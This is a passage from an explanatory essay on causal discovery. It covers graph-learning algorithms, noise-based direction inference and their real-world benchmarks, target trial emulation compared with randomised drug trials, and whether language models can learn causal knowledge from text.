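A typical program starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between smoke and surges because the two are unrelated. It also removes the lines from smoke and surges to people leaving, because once we know whether the alarm rang, neither gives more information about whether people left. The three remaining lines connect the alarm to smoke, surges and people leaving.

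Because smoke and surges are unrelated, the alarm cannot cause either of them, so the lines from both become arrows pointing into the alarm, making it a collider. If people's leaving also caused the alarm, smoke and leaving would be unrelated overall but related when we looked only at alarms. The records show the opposite pattern, so the arrow must run from the alarm to people leaving. A hidden common cause of the alarm and the leaving would not match the records either. The program can correctly predict that ringing the alarm by hand will empty the building, although nobody in the records ever rang it by hand.

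This works only if faithfulness holds, and thermostats and other controllers violate it. It also needs data on the surges. Records of only smoke, the alarm and people leaving would be like those of the three lamps. They would fit a chain of causes running in either direction, or a graph in which the alarm causes both of the others, and no test of independence could distinguish these three graphs.

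The distribution of the noise can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when independence tests cannot. Suppose X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus noise N, which is also −1 or +1.

| X | N | Y = X + N | Error predicting Y from X (Y − X) | Error predicting X from Y (X − Y/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
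| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

The last two columns show the errors of the best straight-line prediction in each direction. When we predict Y from X, the error is −1 or +1 equally often, whatever X is. When we predict X from Y, the error is always zero if Y is −2 or +2, and never zero if Y is 0. Only the first direction fits the assumption that a cause is independent of the noise in its effect. If X and N both had bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, the errors would be independent in both directions and we could not tell from the data which was right. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same idea can be used to recover a whole graph, as long as the relationships are straight lines, the noise is non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes or causal loops.

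### How well does causal discovery work on real systems?

Methods that use noise to infer which of two variables causes the other work less well on real data than on simulated data. In 2016, Joris Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. One of the better methods was right 63 per cent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

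Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test using data from experiments in which biologists switched off individual genes in human cells. The data included more than 200,000 measurements of cells after such interventions. In the initial evaluation, many methods performed poorly with so many genes. Methods that could use the interventions had done better on simulated data than methods that used only the passive measurements, but they did no better on the real data, so they had failed to use much of the most useful information.

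Simulations can make an algorithm look better than it is. Alexander Reisach and colleagues noticed in 2021 that in many simulated systems, variables further down the causal chain vary more, because noise accumulates at each step. An algorithm can then find the causal order by ranking variables by how much they vary. This stops working when the units change, for instance from metres to kilometres. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *CausalProfiler* that minor changes to a simulation can dramatically alter which causal method performs best. They propose testing methods on many randomly generated systems instead of a few chosen by hand. This would show when a method fails, but researchers would still need real interventions to find out whether its assumptions hold in a cell or an economy.

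For now, the output of these algorithms is best treated as a list of hypotheses. A biologist who can test only 50 of 10,000 possible gene interactions might still find such a list very useful.

### Comparing medical records with trials

Medicine has the best large test of what passive data can establish when analysts choose their assumptions carefully. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts. They then look for patients in existing records who fit the plan.

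The plan prevents some errors unrelated to hidden confounders. Suppose an analyst counts patients as treated from the day of diagnosis, although they started the drug six months later. Anyone who died in those six months cannot be in the treated group, so the drug seems to save lives. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. Its emulation agreed with the randomised trial, while traditional analyses with similar timing errors gave the opposite result.

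For the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They compared people starting one drug with similar people starting another, matching them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan publicly before analysing the outcomes. Some of the results are below. A figure under 1 means patients on the tested drug did better.

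| Trial | Randomised result | Records, before matching | Records, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In HORIZON, the drug appeared useless before matching and beneficial afterward, which was correct. In SAVOR-TIMI, matching removed only about half of the error, and the estimate still showed a clear effect, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86, for a drug that made no difference in the trial. In PARADIGM-HF, matching made the estimate worse.

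Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. For the 16 trials that researchers could imitate closely with the records, it was 0.93, and 88 per cent of the estimates from the records fell within the trial's confidence interval. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53, and half of the estimates fell within the interval. Trials were hard to imitate closely when, for example, treatment began in hospital, because insurance claims do not show which drugs a patient received there.

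Some of the disagreements may come from differences in what the trials and the records measure, rather than from errors in the records. Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) describes a "take-away-what-works" trial, in which 38 per cent of patients were already on three drugs and some had to stop one of them to take part. Such a trial partly measures the harm of stopping a drug, which records of people starting one do not. Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, found that three design differences accounted for much of the disagreement: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier treatments on entering the trial, and drugs that take a long time to work.

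The figure of 0.93 warrants caution. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose main confounders were measurable, and they defined close imitation only after the project was under way. The results of 30 of the 32 trials were available in advance. The other two emulations were real predictions, and both agreed with the trials, but one trial's confidence interval, 0.59 to 2.79, was so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed.

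The 2026 review by Wang, Tang and colleagues applied similar criteria to 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close imitations. The average difference between emulations and trials was close to zero, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so this does not show that individual emulations were accurate. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews of drug studies, also found little difference on average but large differences in many individual comparisons.

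These results are still much better than those for Facebook advertisements, probably partly because the drug studies had less confounding to remove. They compared two groups of patients who had the same disease and were starting a drug for it, so the groups were already quite similar. People who see an advertisement differ from those who do not, because a system chose them for their likely response.

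### Can a model learn causes from text?

Large language models learn mostly by predicting recorded text, which looks like an extreme case of passive data. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that more data of the same kind would not have shown whether smoking causes cancer. Answering that question took expert knowledge or a different kind of data.

But text often contains both data and an account of how the data were produced. A document might include the 1,000 rows of the video log and the engineers' statement that a coin toss picked the viewers, which an analyst would need to interpret the rows. A model that reads the document is still passive, since it did not choose who saw the video, but it is reading a record of an experiment that other people ran.

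A record of someone's actions is less useful if it leaves out their reasons, as the drone footage of motorways did. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots less often, and scores less often, when injured. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it when learning from experience, but a coach who has only the match records can't, and will overrate the benefit of shooting. Nothing is hidden in the board game Go, so a program can safely learn from the recorded games of masters. Most anecdotes on the internet are more like the hockey records, because they leave out some of the reasons people acted as they did.

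Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots". On their account, a model that correctly answers whether altitude affects temperature has learned which causal statements tend to appear together in text, and has learned nothing from temperatures themselves. The criticism seems right about where much of the knowledge comes from, but most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it, and they still know it. Second-hand causal knowledge becomes a problem when the text is wrong, or when the question is about something nobody has studied.

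To answer a new question, a model would need a strategy for investigating it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether passive training can teach such strategies. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented on a small system of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. On new systems, the trained agents ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models could also learn such strategies from a few written examples that included explanations.

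This result is consistent with the limits of passive data. The recordings showed interventions, and the agents learned a method from them. They learned about each new system from their own experiments. An agent that could only watch the new systems would have faced the same ambiguity as the analyst with the video log.

People and models can have a sound method and still use it badly. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a task from developmental psychology, which is to work out which objects switch on a machine. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but much worse when two objects had to be present together, even when the evidence was equally good. Adults show a similar bias. The models' bias shrank considerably when the researchers made them list possible explanations and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted. Those models are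 now old, and newer ones may not need this help.
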